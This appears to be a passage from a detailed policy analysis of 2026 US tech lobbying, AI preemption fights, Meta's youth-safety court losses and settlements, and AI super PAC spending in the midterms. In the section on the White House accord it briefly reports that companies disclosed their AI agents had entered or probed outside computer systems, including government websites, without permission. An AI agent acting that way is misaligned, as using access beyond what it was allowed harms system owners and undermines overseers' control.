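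By early December the full Senate had not voted on the bill. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again. Meta had already concluded in August, when it settled with a group of states, that the bill would not pass this Congress. "We didn't get there this Congress," an official told reporters, adding that the settlement was "designed to lead us to basically the same place". The official said legislation would have been better because it would also bind Meta's competitors.

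### The attempt to preempt state AI laws

The campaign to override state AI laws had begun long before the verdicts. After the Senate rejected a ban on state regulation in 2025, House Republican leaders tried to revive it in the annual defense bill, StateScoop reported. In a December executive order, Trump told his advisers to draft a federal law.

The White House published its proposal on Friday, 20 March 2026, four days before the New Mexico verdict. It covered seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property and the preemption of certain state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. It asked Congress to preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers and to avoid creating a new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry praised the proposal. AI companies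 thus had White House support for protection from some lawsuits before either jury had ruled against a social media company.

Two attempts at a compromise followed in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group said their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

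The second attempt tied the AI dispute to child safety. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn and other senators. Congress would block state AI regulation for three years and, in return, pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people from unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness. Blackburn had helped defeat the 2025 ban because Congress had not yet passed protections for children, and the package included them.

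Winning preemption now required accepting child safety measures, which gave Meta unusual leverage. The company could offer to stop fighting the Kids Online Safety Act if the final package included something it wanted, such as immunity or age checks by app stores. OpenAI and Nvidia cared about the package mainly for its AI provisions, so an industry-wide push for it would not show that every company was reacting to the verdicts.

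Congress passed neither plan before the midterms. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

States kept passing laws on children's online safety while Meta was asking Congress to override them. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed 13 such bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One of them bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay, personalized feeds and other features the law considers addictive. K.G.M.'s lawyers had attacked some of the same features at trial.

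In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the differing state AI laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victories, though the new Congress might eventually agree on a federal standard.

### The White House accord and the blocked safety bills

By September, incidents involving AI agents, which can act on their own, had given Washington a different reason to consider regulation. Companies disclosed that their agents had entered or probed outside computer systems, including government websites, without permission. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI said it would match Anthropic's commitments.

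On 29 September Trump, who had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month, signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors.

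Zuckerberg helped design the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Zuckerberg began thinking about the idea at a White House state dinner the week before. If so, his access to the president led to a policy within days. But the accord deals with the safety of the most advanced AI models, not with teenagers on Instagram, and it gave Meta no protection from the lawsuits it was losing.

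Congress did not add binding rules. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues reported. One senator's objection is usually enough to stop such an attempt, so blocking it is much easier than defeating a bill in an ordinary vote. The White House also preferred self-policing to new regulation, which gave Republicans a reason to object even without pressure from companies.

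### Where the companies disagreed

In April, the two largest AI startups, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported rival bills in Illinois. The bill OpenAI favored would limit liability, including for disasters that cause more than $1 billion in property damage, Munis reported. Anthropic supported SB 3261, which called for published safety plans and a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

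The bill OpenAI supported limited who could be made to pay after a disaster, while Anthropic's required developers to disclose risks and incidents, ideally before anyone was hurt. A legislature could have passed both, but each company's choice shows what it was willing to put political effort into. Only OpenAI's bill resembles the protection from lawsuits that Meta sought in Washington.

In February, Anthropic said Congress should not override state laws unless it enacted stronger safeguards. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October the company circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state laws, including California's main law on transparency for advanced AI.

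Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block a model, but only if a foreseeable and imminent disaster threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that its developer could no longer control.

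Safety advocates said the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. The draft meets Anthropic's own February test only if its outside evaluations would protect the public better than the state laws it would remove.

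Social media companies had conflicting aims too. Meta wanted app stores to check users' ages, which would have given new duties to Google, its co-defendant in Los Angeles.

### Whether lobbying changes policy

Political scientists have found that the side with more money does not reliably win. The best-known large study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues. They picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports and asked each about a recent issue. The resulting 98 issues included obscure ones that a study of famous political fights would have missed. The team then interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for up to four years.

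Policy did not change on about 60 percent of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that wealthy organizations often oppose each other, as Meta and Google did over age checks. Another is that changing a law is much harder than keeping it, because a bill can fail at any of several stages.

That second reason matters for Meta because the company only had to stop Congress from acting to block the Kids Online Safety Act, which had already failed once, but had to persuade both chambers to act to win immunity or override state laws. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that a larger lobbying budget would have won Meta immunity, especially after the bill's sponsor had rejected it.

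The study is limited because it covers issues from 1999 to 2002, before social media and super PACs. The average effect can be small even when lobbying has a large effect on a minor clause that few people notice. Lobbying may also benefit a company by keeping a subject off the agenda, which is hard to detect by following issues that lobbyists are already working on.

Lobbying can be worth the cost even if it rarely succeeds. In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), the economist Karam Kang studied energy companies' lobbying on federal bills in 2007 and 2008. Kang estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law, but that the average return on that spending was more than 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

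If immunity would have saved Meta $10 billion, roughly the legal charge it recorded in the third quarter of 2026, then raising the chance of immunity by a tenth of a percentage point would have been worth $10 million. That is more than Meta spent on all its federal lobbying that quarter.

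## Larger court losses and the lobbying that followed, May to October 2026

Meta's court losses and settlements grew from hundreds of millions of dollars in March 2026 to tens of billions by October, while its federal lobbying hardly changed. May to October is a much better test of Issue One's claim than the first quarter, because only eight days of that quarter came after the first verdict. The best evidence for the claim also comes from this period, since the eleven organizations' combined lobbying rose in the spring.

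### From Kentucky to New Mexico, May to August

School districts across the country had sued social media companies over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. One in Kentucky settled in May, so no jury ruled on its claims. A settlement sets no precedent, but other districts could take it as a sign that the companies would pay to avoid a trial.

In June, a Los Angeles court refused Meta and Google's request to void the March verdict in favor of K.G.M., and Meta appealed in July. Meta's share of the award was only $4.2 million, so the appeal matters mainly for its effect on other cases. Rejection of Judge Carolyn Kuhl's reasoning on harmful design by a higher court would weaken thousands of similar lawsuits in California, while agreement with it would make them harder for the companies to stop before trial.

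In the second phase of New Mexico's youth safety case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the public nuisance claim without a jury in May. He ruled against Meta on 6 August. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he awarded the state about $567 million to reduce the harm and ordered Meta to change how it provides its services there. With the jury's $375 million penalty, the awards against Meta in the case totaled about $942 million.

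The design orders could matter more than the money. Meta would have to maintain a separate version of its apps for one small state or make the changes more widely. Other states could ask their own judges for similar orders.

### The settlement with the states

On 26 August Meta settled with nearly all the states over its effect on teenagers' mental health. Early accounts put the agreement at up to $17.1 billion, but Meta's quarterly report, dated 21 October, gives a maximum of about $18.59 billion. Rijo lists 52 attorneys general who settled with Meta, from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The agreement does not cover the cases that Florida, New Mexico and the US Virgin Islands brought.

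The quarterly report divides the total into four parts.

| Part | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Teen mental health claims, fixed | About $12.7 billion | Yearly installments over 10 years |
| Teen mental health claims, conditional | About $5.3 billion | State by state, subject to two conditions |
| Privacy claims | About $500 million | Covers 49 states and territories |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $75 million | Goes to a committee of the states |
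| Maximum | About $18.59 billion | |

The conditional $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube. Meta will presumably owe it only if they accept similar limits, since a Meta official complained in August that a settlement, unlike a law, would not bind the company's competitors. If so, Meta agreed to pay more if its rivals are also restricted, and the states gained a financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube.

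People can therefore describe the agreement with different figures. Meta owes about $13.3 billion regardless of what TikTok and YouTube do, and the $18.59 billion maximum adds the conditional payments. The privacy claims and legal costs explain only about $0.6 billion of the gap between that maximum and the earlier $17.1 billion figure. Rijo notes that Meta's quarterly report and the court filing divide the fixed and conditional payments differently, which may account for the other $0.9 billion.

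Meta's $9.89 billion legal charge for the third quarter is lower than all of these figures, probably because money due over ten years is worth less than the same sum paid today. For example, at an interest rate of 6 percent, ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion starting a year from now are worth about $9.3 billion today. Adding the privacy money and the legal costs gives $9.9 billion, so a $13.3 billion obligation can appear in the accounts as a much smaller charge. Meta may have used a different rate.

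Even the fixed payments are manageable for Meta. An installment of $1.27 billion is about 0.6 percent of the company's 2025 revenue.

### The $25 billion judgment

In a separate case, New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta for misleading users. The case began as a privacy dispute and grew to include claims about how Meta moderates content. Rijo reports that on 25 September a jury found Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 43.9 million times. On 21 October the court set a penalty of $25 billion.

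That is about $570 per violation, about a ninth of the legal maximum that jurors had applied in March, but there were 585 times as many violations.

| | Youth safety case (March) | Misleading users (October) |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 75,000 | 43.9 million |
| Penalty for each violation | $5,000 | About $570 |
| Total penalty | $375 million | $25 billion |

At the maximum rate per violation, the October penalty would have been about $220 billion, more than Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge could therefore set a record penalty with a rate far below that maximum.

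The number of violations is an obvious target for Meta's appeal. It is about 21 times New Mexico's population, so it cannot represent one violation per resident. A higher court could accept the jury's finding of deception but still decide that the state counted too many violations, and a different counting method could remove most of the penalty.

The $25 billion equals about 45 days of Meta's 2025 revenue. The court also set interest at 15 percent a year, which Rijo calculates as $3.75 billion. At that rate, 14 hours of interest is more than Meta spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter.

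Meta said it had set money aside for the judgment but did not disclose how much. It also did not make clear whether the sum covers interest or counts toward the third or fourth quarter. The company warned investors that it might have to post a bond during its appeal, which "could result in significant costs."

### Appeals and cases still open

By late October none of the large New Mexico judgments was final. On 8 September Meta had asked the court to vacate both the $375 million penalty and the $567 million nuisance judgment, and the court had paused enforcement. Meta said it intended to appeal in the $25 billion case, where the judge still had to decide whether to also order changes to the company's conduct. Meta had also begun its appeal of the Los Angeles verdict.

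More trials were likely because the August agreement was with attorneys general and did not by itself end the thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts. In *October 2026*, Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who is suing the company, mentions another social media addiction trial that month (Stonelake, 2026).

The order of these events matters as much as the sums when testing whether losses increase lobbying. The Kentucky settlement and the Los Angeles ruling came in the second quarter. The nuisance judgment and the settlement with the states came in the middle of the third quarter, and the September verdict came six days before it ended. The $25 billion penalty, Meta's largest loss, came three weeks after the third quarter ended, so no lobbying report published so far covers the period after it.

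### Lobbying by quarter

The table gives federal lobbying in millions of dollars. A dash marks a figure missing from the published analyses.

| Organization | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 7.08 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.13 | 5.3 | — |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | — |
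| ByteDance | 2.83 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.88 | — |
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 1.97 | Over 1.97 |
| Nvidia | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.25 | Over 1.9 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.2 | Over 1.2 |
| Snap | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | — |
| X | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | — |
| TechNet | 0.57 | — | — | — | 0.37 | 0.44 | — |
| NetChoice | 0.11 | — | — | — | 0.06 | 0.06 | — |
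| Total | About 20 | About 18 | — | — | 20.3 | 21.5 | — |

Issue One often publishes running totals for the year, so many of the 2025 figures come from subtracting one total from the next and may be off by about $100,000. For example, subtraction gives $5.9 million for Meta in the third quarter of 2025, while Axios reported $5.8 million. Several figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Axios' coverage, including Axios (2025) for the second quarter of 2025. Microsoft's first-quarter figure for 2025 also comes from Axios and may leave out some reports that Issue One counts, which would make the second-quarter figure slightly too high.

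TikTok's new US company files its lobbying reports separately from ByteDance and missed the July deadline. Issue One first announced a half-year total of $41 million for the eleven organizations, then raised it to $41.8 million when the late report added $740,000. ByteDance's 2026 figures should include both companies' reports, because ByteDance did all of TikTok's lobbying the previous year.

Issue One compares the $41.8 million with $38 million in the first half of 2025, a rise of about 10 percent. The $41.8 million covers January to June 2026, as in the text of the analysis, but the subheading mistakenly gives April to June, which would make the rate of spending look twice as high as it was.

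The eleven organizations spent only about $300,000 more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In the second quarter, the first full one after the verdicts, they spent about $3.5 million more, a rise of nearly 20 percent. The timing is consistent with Issue One's claim that court losses drove the increase, but other changes that spring could have produced it too, so it matters which organizations spent the additional money.

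### Who spent more after the verdicts

Three AI companies that had no part in the March trials account for about two-thirds of the net increase.

| Organizations | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI | $2.2 million | $4.4 million | +$2.3 million |
| Alphabet | $4.0 million | $5.3 million | +$1.3 million |
| Meta | $5.8 million | $6.0 million | +$0.2 million |
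| ByteDance, Snap | $2.9 million | $2.1 million | −$0.7 million |
| Microsoft, X, TechNet, NetChoice | About $3.2 million | $3.7 million | About +$0.5 million |
| Total | About $18 million | $21.5 million | About +$3.5 million |

Meta faced the largest claims but accounted for only about 5 percent of the increase. ByteDance and Snap, which had settled with K.G.M. before her trial, cut their lobbying. Alphabet is the only one of the four companies she sued that may have substantially increased its lobbying.

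The four companies together spent about $1 million less in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent about $4.3 million more, which exceeds the entire net rise that Issue One reported.

Other large companies did not increase their lobbying the way the AI companies did. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that a group of the biggest US technology companies spent $21.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter, almost the same as in the first. The eight largest defense contractors cut their spending by 3.3 percent. A general rise in corporate lobbying therefore can't explain the AI companies' increased spending.

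### Is Alphabet's increase real?

The size of Alphabet's 2026 increase in lobbying spending depends heavily on which reports are counted. Issue One adds up several reports, while Axios and CNBC use only Google's main report.

| Quarter | Issue One's total for Alphabet | Google's main report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $3.8 million | About $3.0 million | About $0.8 million |
| Q2 2025 | $4.0 million | $3.2 million | $0.8 million |
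| Q3 2025 | $4.4 million | $3.6 million | $0.8 million |
| Q1 2026 | $4.13 million | $2.86 million | $1.27 million |
| Q2 2026 | $5.3 million | $3.57 million | $1.73 million |

Spending in Google's main report did rise between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, by about $0.4 million, or roughly 12 percent. The other $0.9 million of the increase comes from the additional reports in Issue One's total.

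Issue One's 2025 total for Alphabet was already well above the Bloomberg count in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, so a switch from one report to several in 2026 isn't the explanation. But the additional reports added more than twice as much to the total in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

As in the first quarter, the increase may be real, because Alphabet's other subsidiaries lobbied more, or the total may count fees to outside lobbying firms twice.

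The number of lobbyists is consistent with either reason. According to Issue One, Alphabet had 88 lobbyists in the first quarter and 111 in the second, an increase of 23, while the total for the six companies in that count rose by only 17. Alphabet's increase could come from hiring outside firms, new lobbying by a subsidiary or a wider search for reports.

Google's second-quarter lobbying spending rose 33 percent from 2025 to 2026 by Issue One's figures, and 12 percent by Google's main reports. Comparing the $3.2 million in Google's main report for 2025 with Issue One's $5.3 million for 2026 would greatly exaggerate the increase, putting it at 66 percent.

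Even the smaller increase may not be a reaction to the Los Angeles verdict. The Next Web reports that Google's spending rose 25 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but the first quarter was unusually low. The second-quarter figure of $3.57 million was about what Google had spent in the third quarter of 2025, before any verdict. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, describes Google's first-half spending of about $6.5 million as similar to that of previous years.

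Combined lobbying spending by the four companies that K.G.M. sued rose by about 6 percent in the second quarter if Issue One's total is used for Alphabet, but fell by about 1 percent if the figure from Google's main report is used instead.

### Meta's lobbying hardly changed

Meta is the best test of the claim because it lost in both states in March and kept losing afterward. It spent $5.99 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, about 3 percent more than a year earlier. Gold's figure for the third quarter, $5.9 million, is zero to 2 percent higher than a year earlier, depending on which 2025 figure is used. Both increases are within the normal variation in Meta's lobbying budget.

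The second quarter of 2026 looks even more ordinary in longer comparisons. Minkin's growth rates for 2025 imply that Meta spent about $6.0 million in the second quarter of 2024, almost exactly what it spent two years later. Its spending from April to June was therefore roughly the same in 2024, when there were no verdicts, in 2025, when trials were approaching, and in 2026, after two recent losses.

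The court losses may have added some $800,000 to Meta's second-quarter spending, which would support Issue One. Meta's first-quarter spending was 11 percent lower than a year earlier, which could mean the company was cutting back until the verdicts. If that decline had continued, Meta would have spent about $5.1 million in the second quarter. But the first quarter of 2025 was a record for Meta, so the drop is weak evidence of what the company planned to spend a year later.

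The size of Meta's losses also casts doubt on the claim. By the end of September the company had lost the nuisance case, agreed to pay the states more than $13 billion and lost another jury trial. If a few hundred million dollars in penalties had raised its lobbying in the spring, these much larger sums should have raised it further. Instead, Meta spent slightly less on lobbying in the third quarter than in the second.

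One could also reasonably object to this comparison because the August settlement removed many state claims, which may have reduced Meta's need for help from Congress. Meta had also concluded by then that the Kids Online Safety Act would not pass before the end of the year. A company could respond to a court loss by settling, appealing or changing its products, any of which would leave lobbying flat.

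The subjects Meta reported lobbying on also show no sudden change. In the second quarter of 2026 it lobbied on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, according to Axios. But it had also lobbied on children's online safety in the second quarter of 2025. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) lists bills on the same subject for the last quarter of 2025, along with AI regulation and chip exports. The immunity proposal that Reuters revealed in June remains the clearest sign that the lawsuits affected what Meta asked for, and there is no comparable sign in its spending.

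The court losses could still have had a small effect on lobbying. Meta might have cut its lobbying if it had won in March, and nobody can know what it would have spent. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the surge that Issue One described.

### The dispute over $7.5 million

The AI companies' lobbying rose again in the third quarter, though accounts of how much they spent differ by about $1.5 million. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), published by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Nick Schwellenbach puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian article based on official filings, puts it at nearly $6 million and says all three companies set records.

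Counting outside lobbying firms' fees twice would produce this kind of gap. If the three companies paid outside firms about $1.5 million during the quarter, adding up every report that names them would give $7.5 million instead of $6 million.

This explanation can be checked against earlier periods. POGO says the $7.5 million was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. POGO's totals for those two periods can be calculated from these percentages and compared with the companies' own reports.

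| Period | POGO | Companies' own reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $4.7 million (implied) | About $3.8 million | $0.9 million |
| April–June 2026 | $6.1 million (implied) | $4.4 million | $1.7 million |
| July–September 2026 | $7.5 million | Nearly $6 million | About $1.5 million |
| January 2024–September 2026 | $37 million | About $28 million | About $9 million |

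POGO's figure is higher every time, by between a fifth and two-fifths. A method that regularly adds outside firms' income would produce that pattern, but a typing error in one quarter would not.

Other explanations can account for only part of the difference. Axios reported that OpenAI's nonprofit arm filed its own report in the second quarter of 2025 and spent $150,000. Including such reports could be correct, but a similar sum would cover only about a tenth of the 2026 gap. Late or corrected reports may also explain a small part of it. An earlier version of POGO's article gave the increases as 22 percent and nearly 60 percent.

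Double counting is therefore the most likely explanation, though POGO would have to publish the reports it added together to settle this. Nearly $6 million is the better estimate of what the three companies spent. That is still up about a third from the previous quarter and more than half from a year earlier, so the disagreement does not change the main finding that lobbying was growing quickly at the AI companies and hardly at all at Meta.

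### Why AI companies spent more

New rules on AI are the best explanation for the growth. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. Its models went offline and the company rushed to negotiate, according to Axios. That quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met with officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury, and with members of both chambers of Congress. OpenAI faced government delays in releasing its latest model. These decisions affected what the companies could sell, and they came in the quarter when both set lobbying records.

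The subjects they reported support this explanation, since few are connected to the claims against Meta and YouTube. Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military purchasing and AI in health care. OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

The pressure increased in September, after the companies disclosed the incidents involving their AI agents. Lau and colleagues report that Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm from AI. AI companies could have had good reasons to hire more lobbyists that summer even without the social media companies' trial losses.

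Lobbyists and political experts gave the Financial Times a similar explanation, according to Digi.no's summary. They said the AI industry faced more political fights and was building a permanent presence in Washington. Young companies that had no federal lobbyists four years earlier could be expected to expand their lobbying faster than Meta, which had been building its operation since 2009.

The March verdicts could still have influenced the AI companies indirectly, by raising the prospect of similar claims over chatbots or by strengthening public demand for regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that the companies were spending so much because "the American people are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation." But his explanation covers many public worries about AI, from unemployment to electricity prices, and does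 not depend on the trials.

The November midterm elections are a weaker explanation. The Next Web suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a friendly reception in Washington before the vote, but Meta, Google and Microsoft faced the same elections without a comparable increase. Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms* reports that some lobbying firms had record revenue in the third quarter while others earned less, so the elections did not raise revenue across the industry. Companies can also spend money on elections more directly, through super PACs.

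Planned share offerings may have given OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to lobby. The Next Web notes that both were preparing to go public, and an unexpected export ban or product delay could lower the price investors would pay. The offerings do not explain why lobbying also doubled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 at Nvidia, which has been public for decades, or why Anthropic's lobbying more than doubled in the spring of 2025. They probably made the fights over AI rules more urgent for the two startups without being the main cause of the growth.

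### What the January 2027 reports could reveal

Lobbying reports for October to December are due on 20 January 2027. Of the quarter's 92 days, 72 fall on or after the day of the $25 billion judgment. The reports will therefore cover far more time in which companies could have reacted than the first-quarter reports did in March.

Meta spent $6.6 million in the last quarter of 2025, so a quarterly total of $7 million would be hard to distinguish from its usual variation. A total of $9 million or more would break its quarterly record and be the first strong sign that a court loss had affected its spending.

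The combined total for the eleven organizations will be less useful because the federal government gave AI companies more reasons to lobby in October. Lau and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent security incidents. President Trump also created an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so companies have until about the start of February to influence the assessment.

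## Election spending and the November 2026 midterm results

Super PAC filings give the date of each large gift, so they allow a more direct test of Issue One's claim than lobbying reports do. Nearly all the large gifts to the industry's main super PACs came before the March verdicts, and Meta took $25 million back from its committees over the summer. If the court losses had driven election spending, large new gifts should have followed the verdicts.

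### Two networks with opposing aims

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending on congressional races: Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, and Public First, which supports stronger safeguards. Each has one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans.

The table draws on two trackers of election filings. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* covers the network of that name, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* and its companion pages cover Public First. Public First's receipts run to 30 September and exclude transfers among its own committees.

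| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $29.7 million |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $17.9 million |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| Against Republicans | None | $1.4 million |
| Largest donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Public First Action ($24.3 million), Anthropic employees (more than $3 million) |

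Leading the Future's super PACs raised almost three times as much as Public First's but spent only about 40 percent more on candidates. In March the network planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent less than a third of that on races and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

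One New York primary skews the party breakdown of spending by both Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future spent against only one Democrat, Alex Bores, a state legislator running for Congress, and Public First spent $15.0 million supporting him. In other races, Public First spent more than twice as much supporting Republicans as Democrats.

Published totals vary depending on what they include. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put pro-AI spending at just over $29 million before the election, which seems to exclude money spent against candidates. Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks account for about $64 million of that, so the rest probably came from other AI committees.

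Calling Public First's super PACs "Anthropic-funded" is only partly right. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the nonprofit had to keep Anthropic's $20 million out of federal elections. If it did, the $24.3 million it passed to its super PACs, about four-fifths of what they raised, came from other donors, whom it has not named. But Anthropic's gift could pay for the nonprofit's other work, leaving more of the remaining money for elections.

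### Gifts before and after the verdicts

The largest known gifts fall mostly on one side of the March verdicts.

| Date | Gift or event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman to Leading the Future | $25 million |
| By February 2026 | Meta to its own committees | $65 million |
| 11 February 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz to Leading the Future | $25 million |
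| 12 February 2026 | Anthropic to Public First Action (date announced) | $20 million |
| 24–25 March 2026 | New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts | |
| April to June 2026 | Undisclosed donors to Public First Action | About $30 million |
| May and June 2026 | Anthropic employees to Public First | $3.2 million |
| July and August 2026 | Refunds to Meta from its committees | −$25 million |
| 26 August 2026 | Meta's settlement with the states | |

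Andreessen and Horowitz made their 2026 gifts six weeks before the New Mexico verdict, so nearly all the money Leading the Future raised in the first quarter came before both court losses. Its main super PAC raised almost nothing after March. Americans for Financial Reform lists $75.1 million in receipts by 31 March, and Citation Needed lists the same total after the election.

The one possible exception is $5 million that appears in the receipts of Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, but not in an earlier total in Citation Needed's *Networks*. The source of the money is unclear, but Transformer lists two earlier transfers of exactly $5 million from Leading the Future to Think Big, so the tracker may have counted a transfer as new money.

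Leading the Future also lost a second $25 million donation it had been expecting from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman told staff he had no plans to give it, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Most of the new money after the verdicts went to the side that wants more regulation. Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, up from just over $50 million in April. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million arrived in the last ten days of June. A person familiar with the matter said none of the new money came from Anthropic. The group's organizers attributed the increase to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks on candidates, not to the verdicts.

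The employees' gifts appear to have been timed for the New York primary. Four Anthropic employees gave Public First $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, 11 days before Bores's primary, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the super PAC supporting him, according to Transformer. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta gave the network $250,000 and $100,000 respectively, so some of the money supporting regulation came from people who worked for companies that had lost in court in Los Angeles.

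Anthropic may have given again in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links to a Reuters report dated 22 July about a $20 million donation, but Citation Needed lists only the February gift. Anthropic was not a defendant in either trial.

### Meta's refunds

If court losses had caused companies to spend more on elections, Meta's spending should have risen most. Meta had given $45 million to its national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million to its California committee. The national committee returned $22 million in two payments in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million in August. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report on the refunds.

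The refunds came to 38 percent of Meta's contributions and left it with a net $40 million in the committees. They also cut the total that Issue One counted in April from $190 million to about $165 million. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain further.

The refunds began in July, before Meta lost the New Mexico nuisance case and before it signed the settlement with the states on 26 August. The settlement removed a large legal threat, but it may not explain refunds that started earlier, though settlement talks may have been under way by then. Meta may also have decided that its support would embarrass candidates, or that the committees had more money than they could use. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, put the committees' election spending at only $1.9 million in late June.

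Whatever the reason, Meta withdrew election money in the months when its legal losses were growing fastest. It could still seek influence in other ways. Anastasakos cites an October Washington Post report that Meta had given $5 million toward President Trump's White House ballroom. Other companies that had lost no child-safety case also donated.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which made him an obvious target for Leading the Future. The network spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Transformer lists $15.0 million in support for him from Jobs and Democracy PAC, bringing the two groups' combined spending to about $23 million.

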